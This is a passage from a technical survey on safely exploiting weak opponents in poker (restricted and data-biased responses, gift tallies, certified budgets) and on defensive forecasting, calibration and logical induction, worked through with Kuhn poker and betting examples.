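Much of the evidence also stays hidden. An opponent who folds may have thrown away a hopeless hand, correctly folded a strong one, or folded the winner by mistake, and the program gets the same information in each case. The hands that are shown are a biased sample, since players are more likely to stay in with good cards.

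Strong players change their style during a match, which makes old observations misleading. Vexbot therefore gave observations less weight as they aged. At one typical setting, the last 20 observations of a situation made up about 64% of the estimate. Discounting old observations faster lets a program keep up with changes but makes its estimates noisier. Billings warned that an expert could predict how such a program would overreact and stay ahead of it.

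But progress in solvers probably mattered most. PsOpti's models had about 10⁷ states in 2003, and by 2007 counterfactual regret minimization could handle 10¹². PsOpti's weaknesses came from errors in approximating equilibrium, so better solutions could remove them without any data about opponents. Vexbot's victory over PsOpti4 therefore showed that the approximation was poor, but revealed little about equilibrium play itself. In 2004, Billings and his colleagues wrote that computing a true equilibrium of Texas hold'em would not be feasible in the foreseeable future. Eleven years later, Cepheus came within 1 mbb/g of equilibrium in the two-player limit game. Libratus and its successors then applied the equilibrium approach to no-limit.

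### The money left with weak players

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy does not adapt to its opponent's habits, so better solvers don't resolve the modellers' original objection. For example, if the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with every J but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, the first player's best response is to check every hand and call every bet with Q or K. This wins an average of 1/6 of an ante per hand (−1 with J, 0 with Q and 3/2 with K). An equilibrium first player loses an average of 1/18 of an ante per hand to the same opponent, so over 200 hands it averages about 44 antes less than the best response.

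*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) cites two 2005 papers, by Finnegan Southey and colleagues and by Hoehn and colleagues, as evidence that equilibrium play can miss most of the winnings available against a fixed, flawed opponent. Hoehn and colleagues also measured how much a player loses by exploring an unknown opponent's play during a short match. Billings took a cautious lesson from Hoehn's work, which found serious limits on fast learning even in a game as small as Kuhn poker.

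The leading equilibrium programs still don't try to win this money. Murgoci and colleagues point out that these programs treat each hand as a separate encounter and discard everything they could have learned from earlier ones. In 2006 Billings suggested that a program could combine the two aims by playing an equilibrium strategy while observing a new opponent, and departing from it only when it has found a profitable weakness and can limit the risk.

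## Exploiting weak opponents while limiting one's own losses

A program that deviates from equilibrium to exploit one opponent usually gives some other opponent a chance to exploit it. Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much the program could lose by deviating.

### What a gain costs in Kuhn poker

The second player in the earlier example never bluffs with J but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Suppose the first player always bets K, bluffs with J one time in three, checks Q, and calls a bet with Q at rate $c$. This is an equilibrium strategy when $c$ = 2/3. A lower $c$ saves chips against this opponent, who bets after a check only with K, so calling with Q always loses.

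The first player averages −1 with J and 7/6 with K. With Q, the first player wins 1 against J and loses $1 + c$ against K, for an average of $-c/2$. The overall average is

$$\frac{-1 - c/2 + 7/6}{3} \;=\; \frac{1}{18} - \frac{c}{6},$$

which beats the game value of −1/18 by $1/9 - c/6$.

The best reply to a low $c$ is to bluff with every J. When the deal is Q against J, a bluff earns the second player $1 - 3c$ on average and a check earns −1, so bluffing gains $2 - 3c$. On the other hand, a first player who calls less often also pays off K less often. When the deal is Q against K, the second player earns $2/3 - c$ less than at equilibrium. Each deal comes up one time in six, so the exploitability is

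$$\frac{(2 - 3c) - (2/3 - c)}{6} \;=\; \frac{2}{9} - \frac{c}{3}.$$

| How often the first player calls with Q | Gain against the never-bluffer (antes per hand) | Exploitability (antes per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/18 |
| 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

For each unit the first player stands to gain from a never-bluffer by deviating from unexploitable play, they risk losing two to an opponent who knows the perfect counter-strategy. If the opponent must be one of these two types, the first player should deviate only when the chance of facing the never-bluffer is above two in three.

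How much a player must risk for a given gain differs from game to game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If that player favors heads enough to win an average of $\lambda$ against an opponent who shows heads, they lose an average of $\lambda$ against one who shows tails. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy in this game can win the same amount while risking a smaller loss.

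Some best responses are more exploitable than others that gain the same amount. Against the never-bluffer, betting and checking J both lose 1 on average, so a first player who bets every J, bets every K and never calls with Q also gains the full 1/9. But an opponent with Q can profitably call every bet, which raises the exploitability from 2/9 to 4/9. Tossing a coin before each hand to choose between this strategy and equilibrium gains 1/18 with an exploitability of 2/9, twice what the table shows for the same gain.

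### Restricted Nash response

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed choosing the strategy that earns the most against the opponent model among those with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute the same kind of strategy with an ordinary equilibrium solver.

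1. Write the opponent model as a complete strategy.
2. Add a hidden coin toss to the start of every hand. With probability $p$ the opponent must follow the model for that hand, and otherwise the opponent can play freely. The program doesn't see the result.
3. Solve this altered game, for example with counterfactual regret minimization.
4. Use the program's half of the solution, which is called a restricted Nash response.

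With $p = 0$ the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues justify the values in between with the example of an opposing program whose designer has probably made small improvements since the last match. A player might expect the program to play 75% of hands as before, but want protection against whatever it does in the rest.

Suppose the model in Kuhn poker is the never-bluffer. If $p$ is below 2/3, the opponent can play freely in more than a third of hands and can still bluff with J one time in three overall, so the solution is an equilibrium strategy. If $p$ is above 2/3, the opponent can't bluff that often, and the first player should never call with Q. At exactly 2/3, every calling rate in the table is a solution.

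A restricted Nash response earns the most against the model of all strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. To see why, let $\sigma$ be the response, $\varepsilon$ its exploitability and $m$ the model. When the opponent is free, it plays as damagingly as possible, so $\sigma$ earns $v - \varepsilon$ in those hands. Any other strategy $\sigma'$ within the same limit earns at least $v - \varepsilon$ in them. Since $\sigma$ is a best response to the whole mixture,

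$$p\,u(\sigma, m) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon) \;\ge\; p\,u(\sigma', m) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon),$$

and therefore $u(\sigma, m) \ge u(\sigma', m)$. In particular, nothing beats the two-for-one rate in the table.

The never-bluffer has a single weakness, so the rate is constant. An opponent in a larger game has many weaknesses, and some can be exploited with much less risk than others. A restricted response with a small $p$ exploits those first, while a best response goes to extremes at every decision, even where the model gives hardly any reason to prefer one action. Mixing the best response with equilibrium only scales its gain and its exploitability down together. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em who calls far too often, Li and Huang found that a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ and a perfect model captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

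Johanson and colleagues tested best responses and restricted responses in limit hold'em. They modelled seven programs, computed both responses to each model, and played every response against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium. They chose $p$ so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g in the simplified game they were solving. The table gives winnings in mbb/g for four of the seven models.

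| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight | Equilibrium: against that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |

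A60 is a very weak program, but all six best responses to other programs lost to it. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against A60 and A80 but seldom lost much to any opponent. The equilibrium program averaged 56 over the same eight opponents, about the same as the restricted responses, so their advantage over it comes mainly against opponents like the one they modelled.

Johanson and colleagues tested whether a program could pick the right response during play. They gave one program four restricted responses to choose from and gave a second program four best responses. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar competition programs, the program with restricted responses did better than an equilibrium strategy, while the one with best responses did worse.

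### Data-biased response

A single $p$ applies the same confidence to every part of the model, but a model built from observed hands is good in common situations and guesswork in rare ones. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested the effect of this on a slightly too aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/g to any strategy in the simplified game. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the restricted response more exploitable and less profitable. Even a million hands were useless if the program had played them against itself, because those hands never reached large parts of the game, and there the model defaulted to always calling.

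Data-biased response sets a separate probability at each information set $I$. If the program has seen the opponent act there $n_I$ times, the opponent must follow the model with probability

$$P(I) \;=\; P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I}$$

and is free otherwise. Where there are no observations, the probability is zero and the program prepares for the worst, so it needs no default. This version stopped overfitting, and so did two others that required about ten observations for full confidence. A version that trusted the model fully after a single observation still overfitted. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, a data-biased response gained very little, but for $P_{\max}$ below 1 it also became only slightly more exploitable.

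The formula has a Bayesian justification. Johanson and Bowling proved that when $P_{\max} = 1$, the response does best in the worst case over a set of prior beliefs about the opponent, where $s$ limits the weight of each prior, measured in observations.

The constant $s$ matters a great deal. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player has seen the second player check J after a check $n$ times and never bet it, and the model matches equilibrium everywhere else. The free part of the opponent can then bluff at most $s/(s+n)$ of the time. Once $n$ exceeds $2s$, this is below 1/3 and the first player stops calling with Q. With $s = 1$, as in the experiments, this takes only three checks. But an equilibrium opponent checks all of its first three jacks 30% of the time, so the first player would often accept an exploitability of 2/9 for no gain.

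Both methods solve the whole game in advance. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) extends restricted responses to larger games by searching a limited distance ahead during play. Its bound on exploitability depends on the errors in its estimates.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose up to its exploitability on every hand of a match. A stricter standard requires the expected total winnings over the match to be at least the game value times the number of hands, whatever the opponent does. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that no program could meet this standard and still exploit an opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) explains that they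 then disproved the conjecture.

Their idea is to let the program risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already cost the opponent. They call an opponent's strategy a gift if it fails to be a best response to some equilibrium strategy. Someone who plays a gift strategy earns less than their game value against that equilibrium, so a program playing it gets ahead in expectation without taking any risk. The program keeps a running tally $k$ of these amounts, starting from zero:

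$$k_{t+1} \;=\; k_t + u(\sigma_t, \tau_t) - v .$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the program's strategy in hand $t$. The opponent's strategy is unknown, so the program assumes $\tau_t$, the most damaging strategy consistent with the cards and actions it saw. The program plays a best response to its model only if the response's exploitability is at most $k$, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. Another version always plays the most profitable strategy with exploitability at most $k$. The tally leaves out chips won by luck because they are not evidence of the opponent's mistakes.

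A second player who never bluffs in Kuhn poker is making a frequency mistake rather than giving a gift, because every equilibrium strategy for the first player still earns exactly −1/18 against it. The tally of gifts therefore stays at zero, and the first player can never safely stop calling.

Suppose the never-bluffer also sometimes calls a bet with J. This is a gift, but among equilibrium strategies, only those that bet K profit from it. If the first player bets every K, an opponent who calls with J loses an extra ante when the deal is K against J, or 1/6 of an ante per hand. Once a showdown reveals such a call, the tally rises to 1/6. The first player can then lower $c$, the calling rate with Q, to 1/6, where the exploitability $2/9 - c/3$ is also 1/6, and save 1/12 of an ante in the next hand. If the first player sees no further mistake in that hand, the tally drops back to zero and they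 return to equilibrium play.

This is very cautious, and the guarantee depends on that caution. An earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling also adjusted the allowance during play, but it added a small, shrinking bonus each hand and guaranteed the game value only as the match length approached infinity. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimization with equilibrium play to exploit suboptimal opponents with "essentially no expected risk" in repeated zero-sum games.

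The tally also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value in the formula with the worst-case result of the program's approximate strategy. The program then counts as a gift anything the opponent could have taken from it but didn't. This gives the weaker guarantee that exploitation never makes the program's worst case worse than it already was.

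### Checking a strategy before playing it

CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), which Li and Huang published in July 2026, sets a fixed limit on exploitability and checks every strategy against it. It uses the opponent model only to find candidate strategies, so a bad model can reduce the program's profit without raising its exploitability above the limit.

The program starts with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each of 12 kinds of situation. It keeps a confidence sequence around each frequency, which is a range that, with a stated probability, contains the true frequency throughout the match. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data, so a program that checked one after every hand would eventually detect a weakness that isn't there. CS-RNR limits the chance of any false alarm to about 5% per match against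 an opponent whose strategy doesn't change.

If the whole range lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency, the program treats the difference as real. It puts the smallest deviation consistent with the range into its model and computes data-biased responses at several levels of $p$. It then computes an exact best response to each of these strategies in the full game to find the strategy's exploitability, which Li and Huang call the certificate. The program uses a strategy only if its certificate is within budget, and it plays that strategy without changing it after the check.

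Li and Huang tested this in Leduc poker against 24 scripted opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the other twelve deviated from it slightly everywhere. Each match lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. They mainly compared it with a binary gate, which tries exploiting a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only if its winnings confirm the weakness. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium in the last fifth of the match.

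| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | not computed |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the binary gate and stayed within budget. The plain mixture used the same opponent model and gained slightly more, but it overshot the budget 13.6 times. As in Kuhn poker, a best response to a model close to equilibrium breaks ties in extreme ways, and this carries over to the mixture.

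The comparison with the gate overstates CS-RNR's advantage, since the gate never committed to exploiting any of the twelve opponents whose deviations were small and widespread. The fixed data-biased response did almost as well as CS-RNR and also stayed within budget, but nothing guaranteed that it would. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, fixing $p$ at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. The certificate therefore matters more than the schedule for changing $p$.

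Li and Huang's guarantee is also looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, even if the opponent has made no mistakes.

### Learning to exploit without a guarantee

AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues presented in May 2026, learns to exploit opponents from experience. A transformer processes the complete record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and other parts of the program handle the current hand. The program trained with PPO against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of older versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

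In Leduc, the program won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the eight weak players it had trained against and 1.16 against twelve it had never played. An equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and 0.53 against the same groups, and perfect best responses would have averaged about 1.5 and 1.9. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the program, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its profit came from adapting to the particular opponent.

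These gains are a much larger share of the maximum than CS-RNR's, though many of the opponents were much cruder. But nothing limits how much AlphaExploitem could lose. Murgoci and colleagues tested its safety by playing it against an equilibrium strategy, and it nearly broke even in Leduc. That test can't detect frequency mistakes, and they didn't measure the program's exploitability or its results against opponents who adapt.

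StratFormer, the adaptive Leduc poker program by Caen and colleagues, shows that a program trained to exploit opponents can also respond badly to ordinary ones. It averaged 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play over twelve opponents, but most of this gain came from one very aggressive player. Against a player who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play.

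### Slow evidence and feigned weakness

The certificate in CS-RNR requires an exact best response. Computing one takes three milliseconds in Leduc, but nobody can do it in full-size no-limit hold'em. Searches such as local best response can't replace it, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability, and enforcing a budget requires an upper bound.

Small weaknesses also take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to show that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, while 800 hands of Leduc provide between 40 and 155 observations of each kind of situation. With a detector suited to longer matches, CS-RNR found exploitable deviations in 1 of the 12 subtly flawed opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Large weaknesses can stay hidden too if they rarely come up. In a bigger version of Leduc, three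 opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand, but CS-RNR won nothing extra from them in 800 hands.

A program can call more often to see more of the opponent's cards, but calling costs chips. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy used to gather information to meet the same worst-case loss limit as those used for profit.

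An opponent may also fake a weakness. In Kuhn poker, the second player can stop bluffing at no cost while the first player plays equilibrium. Once the first player stops calling with Q, the pretence costs the second player 1/9 of an ante per hand. The second player can then switch to bluffing with every J, which wins 2/9 of an ante per hand until the first player notices. The second player comes out ahead if the first player takes more than half as many hands to notice as they spent profiting from the pretence.

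Li and Huang tested this trick in Leduc with an opponent that showed a serious weakness and then switched to a best response. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) explicitly aims to protect against deceptive opponents as well as tolerate errors in the model. Ganzfried and Sandholm's tally protects completely against this trick in expectation, since a deceiver must first give away at least as much as the program later risks.

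## Forecasts that a known betting strategy cannot profit from

Someone who always prices heads on a fair coin at 90 cents passes the classical Dutch book test but steadily loses money to a bettor who sells at that price. A forecaster who sees each result before setting the next price can prevent such losses if they know how the bettor will respond to every possible price. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced this method, called defensive forecasting, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005).

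### The forecasting game

The game has three players, and each round has four steps.

1. Skeptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ from 0 to 1.
2. Forecaster announces a forecast $p$, the probability that some event will happen.
3. Reality reveals $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Skeptic gains $S(p)(y-p)$.

A positive stake buys that many tickets at price $p$, each paying a dollar if the event happens. A negative stake sells them.

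Skeptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecasts. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, every bet is fair, and a Skeptic who starts with one dollar and never risks debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. Conversely, Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any event with a tiny probability under the forecasts, some betting strategy makes Skeptic rich if the event happens. Any statistical test of the forecasts therefore has a corresponding betting strategy.

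Vovk and colleagues proved that if $S$ is continuous, Forecaster can stop Skeptic's capital from ever growing. This holds even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$, and Skeptic gains nothing.
- If $S$ is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic's gain is $S(1)(y-1)$, which is zero or negative.
- If $S$ is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic's gain is $S(0)\,y$, which is also zero or negative.

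There are no other cases, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero.

Suppose Skeptic announces $S(p) = 3 - 5p$.

| Forecast | Stake | Skeptic's gain if the event happens | Skeptic's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Forecaster announces 0.6, the price at which Skeptic makes no trade. Forecaster can work this out without knowing anything about the event. If Skeptic had announced $S(p) = 3 - 2p$, which is positive for every price from 0 to 1, Forecaster would have announced 1.

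### Bets that jump

Now suppose Skeptic stakes 1 when the forecast is below one half and −1 when it is one half or more, so the stake is never zero. If Reality makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half, Skeptic gains $1-p$ on those forecasts and $p$ on the others, which is at least half a dollar every round. David Oakes and Philip Dawid used examples of this kind in 1985 to show that no deterministic method gives reliable forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes.

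One remedy is to require that Skeptic's stake vary continuously with the forecast. If the stake falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, Forecaster can announce 0.5, where the stake is zero, and lose nothing. The restriction is mild, since a Skeptic whose stake jumps at 0.5 has to distinguish 0.5 from 0.4999999. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory yields a continuous betting strategy.

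The other remedy lets Forecaster randomize. Forecaster announces the probability of making each of several forecasts, Reality chooses the outcome, and then a random draw picks the forecast. Against the jumping stake, Forecaster could choose 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability. If the event happens, Skeptic gains 51 cents or loses 50 cents. If it doesn't, Skeptic loses 49 cents or gains 50 cents. Either way, Skeptic's expected gain is half a cent. If Forecaster halves the gap between the two forecasts every round, Skeptic's total expected gain stays below one cent.

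Randomizing works here for the same reason as in poker. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) reproduces a proof by Vovk and Shafer that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. If Reality had to announce the probability $q$ of making the event happen, Forecaster could reply with $p = q$, and Skeptic's expected gain would be $S(q)(q-q) = 0$. By the minimax theorem, Forecaster can keep Skeptic's expected gain below any chosen positive amount without knowing $q$, by drawing the forecast at random from a suitable mix. Forecaster can reveal the probabilities in the mix as long as the forecast drawn stays secret until the other side has committed.

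Unlike a poker player, who mixes between actions as different as betting and checking, Forecaster only needs to mix between nearly identical forecasts. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proved that for a yes-or-no event, two forecasts are enough, and they can be as close together as Forecaster likes. The proof replaces Skeptic's stake at each forecast with an average of the stakes at nearby forecasts, which removes the jumps and reduces the randomized problem to the continuous one. Forecaster finds a safe forecast for the smoothed stake and then draws at random from the forecasts near it.

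The gap has to keep shrinking, because V'yugin proved that if the possible forecasts always stay at least some fixed distance apart, Reality and Skeptic can together make Skeptic's capital grow without limit. A weather service that announces whole percentages has this problem. In the example above, half a cent per round adds up to 50 dollars over 10,000 rounds.

### How betting forces calibration

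Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at about 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A well-chosen strategy for Skeptic can force Forecaster to make calibrated forecasts.

Let $I(p)$ be a weight that equals 1 at $p = 0.3$ and falls continuously to 0 a short distance away. Skeptic bets a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of current capital, multiplied by this weight, that the event will happen. After $n$ rounds, Skeptic's capital has grown by a factor of

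$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \varepsilon\, I(p_i)(y_i - p_i)\big).$$

If events forecast at about 30% happen more often than that, this product grows exponentially. If the product never exceeds $C$, taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+t) \ge t - t^2$ gives

$$\frac{\sum_i I(p_i)(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i I(p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon \sum_i I(p_i)} + \varepsilon .$$

The left side is the average amount by which outcomes exceeded the forecasts near 0.3. As those forecasts accumulate, the right side falls towards $\varepsilon$.

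Another account with the opposite bet catches forecasts that are too high, and similar pairs of accounts cover the other percentages. Skeptic divides the starting dollar among all the accounts and announces the sum of their stakes, which is still continuous. Forecaster keeps the total from rising above one dollar, and no account can go into debt, so with 20 equal accounts, none can grow more than twentyfold. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 10,000 forecasts near 0.3, the average error is at most $\ln 20/200 + 0.02$, or about 3.5 percentage points.

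Forecaster needs to know only the combined stake, so the same method protects against any collection of continuous strategies that Skeptic can add together. Logical induction extends the idea to all efficiently computable traders at once.

Continuous weights also make calibration easier to reach. With smoothly varying weights, Forecaster can keep the total error after $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that this rate can't be improved. Strict calibration treats each forecast value separately and requires Forecaster to randomize. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) explains how the classical method gets an error of order $T^{2/3}$. Restricting forecasts to a grid of $m$ values adds a rounding error of about $T/m$, and balancing the errors at every grid point adds about $\sqrt{mT}$.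 Over a million rounds, the best grid has about 100 values and each of these errors is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues got the exponent below 2/3 for the first time, though *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) notes that their proof doesn't specify by how much.

### What calibration leaves out

In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* gives the example of an event that happens in every odd round and never in an even one. Always forecasting 1/2 is calibrated, but a forecaster who noticed the pattern could be right every time. The constant forecast lacks resolution, which is the degree to which forecasts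 reflect the information available in each round.

Skeptic can also test resolution by letting the weight depend on the available information $x$ as well as on the forecast. Buying in odd rounds and selling in even ones wins half a dollar every round against the constant forecast of 1/2. A Forecaster who defends against this strategy has to raise its forecasts in odd rounds and lower them in even ones.

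Testing calibration and resolution separately is not enough. The next table shows how often it rains for each of the four combinations of forecast and day, which are equally common.

| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Forecast of 60% | 20% | 100% |

The forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The average forecast and the frequency of rain are also both 50% among odd days and among even days. But a bettor who considers both the forecast and whether the day is odd or even can make an average of 40 cents per ticket, every day. To rule this out, Skeptic needs weights that depend on the forecast and the day together.

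### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) presents the method as bookkeeping. In its simplest example, the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Forecaster announces 1 if the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 otherwise. This amounts to repeating the last outcome, and it keeps the two totals within one of each other.

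For calibration, Forecaster has to track where the errors occurred. Vovk and colleagues simplify Skeptic's combined stake to

$$S(p) \;=\; \sum_{i} K(p, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $K(p, p_i)$ measures how similar the new forecast is to an old one. Suppose past forecasts of 0.3 were too low by a total of 2, and past forecasts of 0.7 were too high by a total of 1. Let the similarity fall steadily from 1 for identical forecasts to 0 for forecasts that differ by 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 then has a similarity of 0.4 to the low forecasts and 0.8 to the high ones, so $S(0.6) = 2 \times 0.4 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0$. Forecaster announces 0.6, where the two kinds of past error cancel.

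The accumulated errors stay small for the same reason as the running totals in regret matching. Here, the middle term in the growth of their sum of squares is twice Skeptic's gain. Forecaster keeps that gain at zero or below, so the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, then rose when the ones began but paused around 0.5.

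The method doesn't model what produces the outcomes, and its guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses those outcomes. Perdomo and Recht show that it can still support good decisions. Suppose the tests check that the forecasts correctly predict the total loss from the actions taken and from every fixed action. Someone who always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss has a total predicted loss no higher than that of any fixed action. Their actual total loss can't be much higher either, so their average regret approaches zero. The proof needs the stakes of the decision to change continuously with the forecast. Carrying an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds some threshold violates this condition, so that case requires randomization.

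### Passing the tests while saying little

A forecaster who only has to pass a known test may do so with useless forecasts. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example, in which the forecaster must name numbers that are at least as high as the outcome 90% of the time. The forecaster can pass without looking at the data by naming the highest possible number nine times in ten and the lowest the rest of the time.

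Vovk notes that contrived forecasts can do better on a test than the true probabilities. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, forecasting 1/2 every time typically leaves the total of the forecasts about 50 away from the number of heads. Forecasting 1/2 for the first toss and then repeating the last outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) leaves the total exactly 1/2 away. Nobody doubts that the true probabilities are more useful, but Vovk calls it a puzzle which other property makes them so.

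The usual reply is to add tests. Predicting that each coin toss will repeat the last one fails a calibration test badly, because half of the outcomes given zero probability happen. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes forecasts as calibrated when no test in a chosen class can tell the forecaster's hypothetical world from the real one. Adding tests to the class makes the forecasts more informative. *Defensive Generation* (2026) applies this approach to outcomes more complex than yes or no.

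Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, present a method that checks whether its errors correlate with its own forecasts or with any of a class of simple predictors. Passing both tests guarantees that, on any sequence, its average squared error approaches or beats that of the best weighted combination of the simple predictors with limited total weight. A constant forecast would fail the tests if one of the predictors could improve on it. Across four real data streams, the method had the lowest error on two, essentially tied for the lowest on a third, and came within 0.001 of the lowest on the fourth. The competing methods that combined 100 predictors took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

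Even with such a guarantee, the method may forecast poorly if no combination of the simple predictors forecasts well. Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can guarantee in advance that a good combination exists.

Adding tests also doesn't help when the forecaster's actions affect the outcome. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk imagines someone who chooses 0 or 1 each round, and the outcome always matches the choice. This person believes the outcome will always be 0, and given that belief, choosing 0 is best, although it brings a loss of 1 every round. The outcome is then always 0, so the forecasts pass every test. Choosing 1 would bring a smaller loss, but the person can discover this only by making the choice that their forecasts imply is worse.

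## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A defensive forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast, but mathematical questions can take much longer to resolve. Someone estimating how likely a program is to print 0 may have to answer years before the program stops. If they have the code, they have all the relevant information but not the time to work out what it implies. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that the laws of probability do not allow this kind of uncertainty, and the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells later called for a weaker Dutch book test. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a test and proves that a computer program can pass it.

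### The criterion

On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$ of a formal language. A share of $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its listed prices.

- A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite set of established sentences every day and never withdraws any. For example, on day $n$ it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.
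- A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes all the published sentences true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that the deductive process hasn't exposed yet.
- A trader is a betting strategy that produces a trading rule for each day. The rule gives the number of shares to buy or sell of finitely many sentences, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's.
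- A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down the rule for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

If a trader buys $s_i(\phi)$ shares of $\phi$ on day $i$ (a negative number means selling), its net worth after $n$ days in a world $W$ is

$$V_n(W) \;=\; \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\phi} s_i(\phi)\,\big[\,W(\phi) - P_i(\phi)\,\big],$$

where $W(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true in $W$ and 0 if it is false. Now take the values of $V_n(W)$ for every day $n$ and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

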